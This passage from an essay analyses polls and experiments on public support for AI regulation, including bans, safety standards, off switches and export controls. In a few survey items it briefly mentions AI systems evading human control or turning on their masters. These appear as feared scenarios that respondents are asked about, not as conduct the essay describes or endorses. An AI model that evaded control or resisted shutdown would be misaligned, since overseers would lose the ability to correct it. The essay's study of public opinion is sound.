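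In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), Carpenter objected that all of Horowitz's scenarios favoured the weapons. Carpenter wrote that Horowitz would have protested if researchers had instead described weapons that "went haywire, turned on their masters, or ended up slaughtering civilians indiscriminately". Carpenter would rather ask plain questions and let people explain their answers.

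That advice is sensible for measuring how many people support a ban, but two of Carpenter's unfair scenarios can be fairly compared with each other. In one a weapon malfunctions, and in the other it rebels against its masters. Matched versions of these stories, like the versions of the waterworks disaster, could show whether the motive changes support for a ban.

### Rules for machines, companies and users

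Gallup found that 80% of US adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. It didn't ask which rules, so respondents could have had almost any in mind. Differences in support between people who imagine different motives are most likely to appear when pollsters ask about particular rules.

In 2023, Public First's British respondents were much more likely to want a new regulator (62%) than to think banning new research into AI was a good idea (20%), and 42% wanted the government to fund more AI research. If most people imagined an unstoppable machine revolt when they heard about AI, a ban on research should have been more popular.

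The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows how much support for a ban depends on the alternative. The institute, a US advocacy group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels on 10 and 11 June 2026 and had them choose between pairs of policies. The temporary ban would stop companies from building more powerful systems until research had proved them safe.

| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
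|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

Support for the ban fell by two-thirds when the alternative was safety standards rather than no regulation. Many of the ban's supporters seem to want only some kind of protection, and will take the ban if nothing else is available. A poll that offered only the ban could therefore easily make it look as if most Americans were frightened enough of AI to want to halt it.

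The standards option mentioned safeguards against both people using AI to make bioweapons and AI evading human control, so voters who feared either one had a reason to choose it. That probably helped the option win, but it also means the 78% figure can't be used to compare the two fears.

Support for the no-regulation option is better evidence. That option made users responsible for anything illegal they did with AI, which might appeal to someone who thinks users are the problem, but only 8% chose it. If about 52% of these voters feared users more, as in Quinnipiac's poll, most of that group must have preferred standards for companies. Even if everyone who chose no regulation or was unsure came from that group, voters who preferred standards would still make up 30 of its 52 percentage points.

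People who fear misuse don't necessarily want to leave it to the police, and may see companies as the easiest place to prevent it. The two polls are only roughly comparable, since one covered likely voters and the other all adults, but the margin is large.

People also support limits on users. In Public First's British poll, 81% agreed that nobody should be allowed to use an AI tool to help them build a bomb. When asked who should decide what AI tools may do, respondents most often chose national governments, regulators and the legal system, while only 21% chose the developers and 16% the users.

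The AI Policy Institute's highest figures came from statements about the machines themselves. 86% of voters supported a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and 84% agreed that losing control of AI was a serious risk that Congress should address. These answers don't necessarily reflect fear of rebellion, because an off switch is just as useful when a sensor breaks. Both items also asked voters to agree or disagree with a statement, and some people agree with such statements out of habit.

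Support for rules aimed at human adversaries differed more by party than support for action on loss of control. Export controls on AI had the widest partisan gap in the survey, with 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats in favor. On loss of control, 87% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans wanted Congress to act. Rules that name a foreign enemy may bring in people's views on foreign policy in a way that a rule about an off switch doesn't.

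The best experiment on particular rules is by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. Respondents compared pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. Each proposal was either national or international, was written by either governments or technology firms, and aimed to promote either people's safety or innovation.

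The researchers combined these features at random, so they could measure how much each one affected people's choices. Safety made a proposal 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than innovation did, about four times the effect of either other feature. The preference for safety was similar in all three areas, although the dangers in an office and on a battlefield are very different.

The other preferences varied by setting. People preferred government rules to company rules for policing and war, but had no clear preference for the workplace. They also favored international rules more for war than for policing or the workplace. The setting had little effect on whether people put safety first, but it affected who they thought should make the rules. This fits a mixture of the two views, with blanket support for safety and more specific opinions about how to achieve it. But war and office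 work differ in many ways besides the dangers of AI, so the cause could be something else, such as armies crossing borders.

Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people who saw AI as risky, or its consequences as unpredictable, had a stronger preference for safety. They randomised the proposals but not these opinions, so this result is a correlation, like the one Bullock and colleagues found. People who called the consequences unpredictable could have been thinking of a machine with a will of its own or, just as easily, of changes in the job market.

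Some people may not distinguish much between dangers when they think about rules. Zou, Zufall and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?* that participants tended to see all AI systems as moderately risky and to want mandatory requirements for all of them. The EU's law instead bans some systems, sets requirements for others and leaves the least risky ones largely alone. Someone who wants the same rules for a spam filter and a police camera is unlikely to have based them on the motives they attribute to each system.
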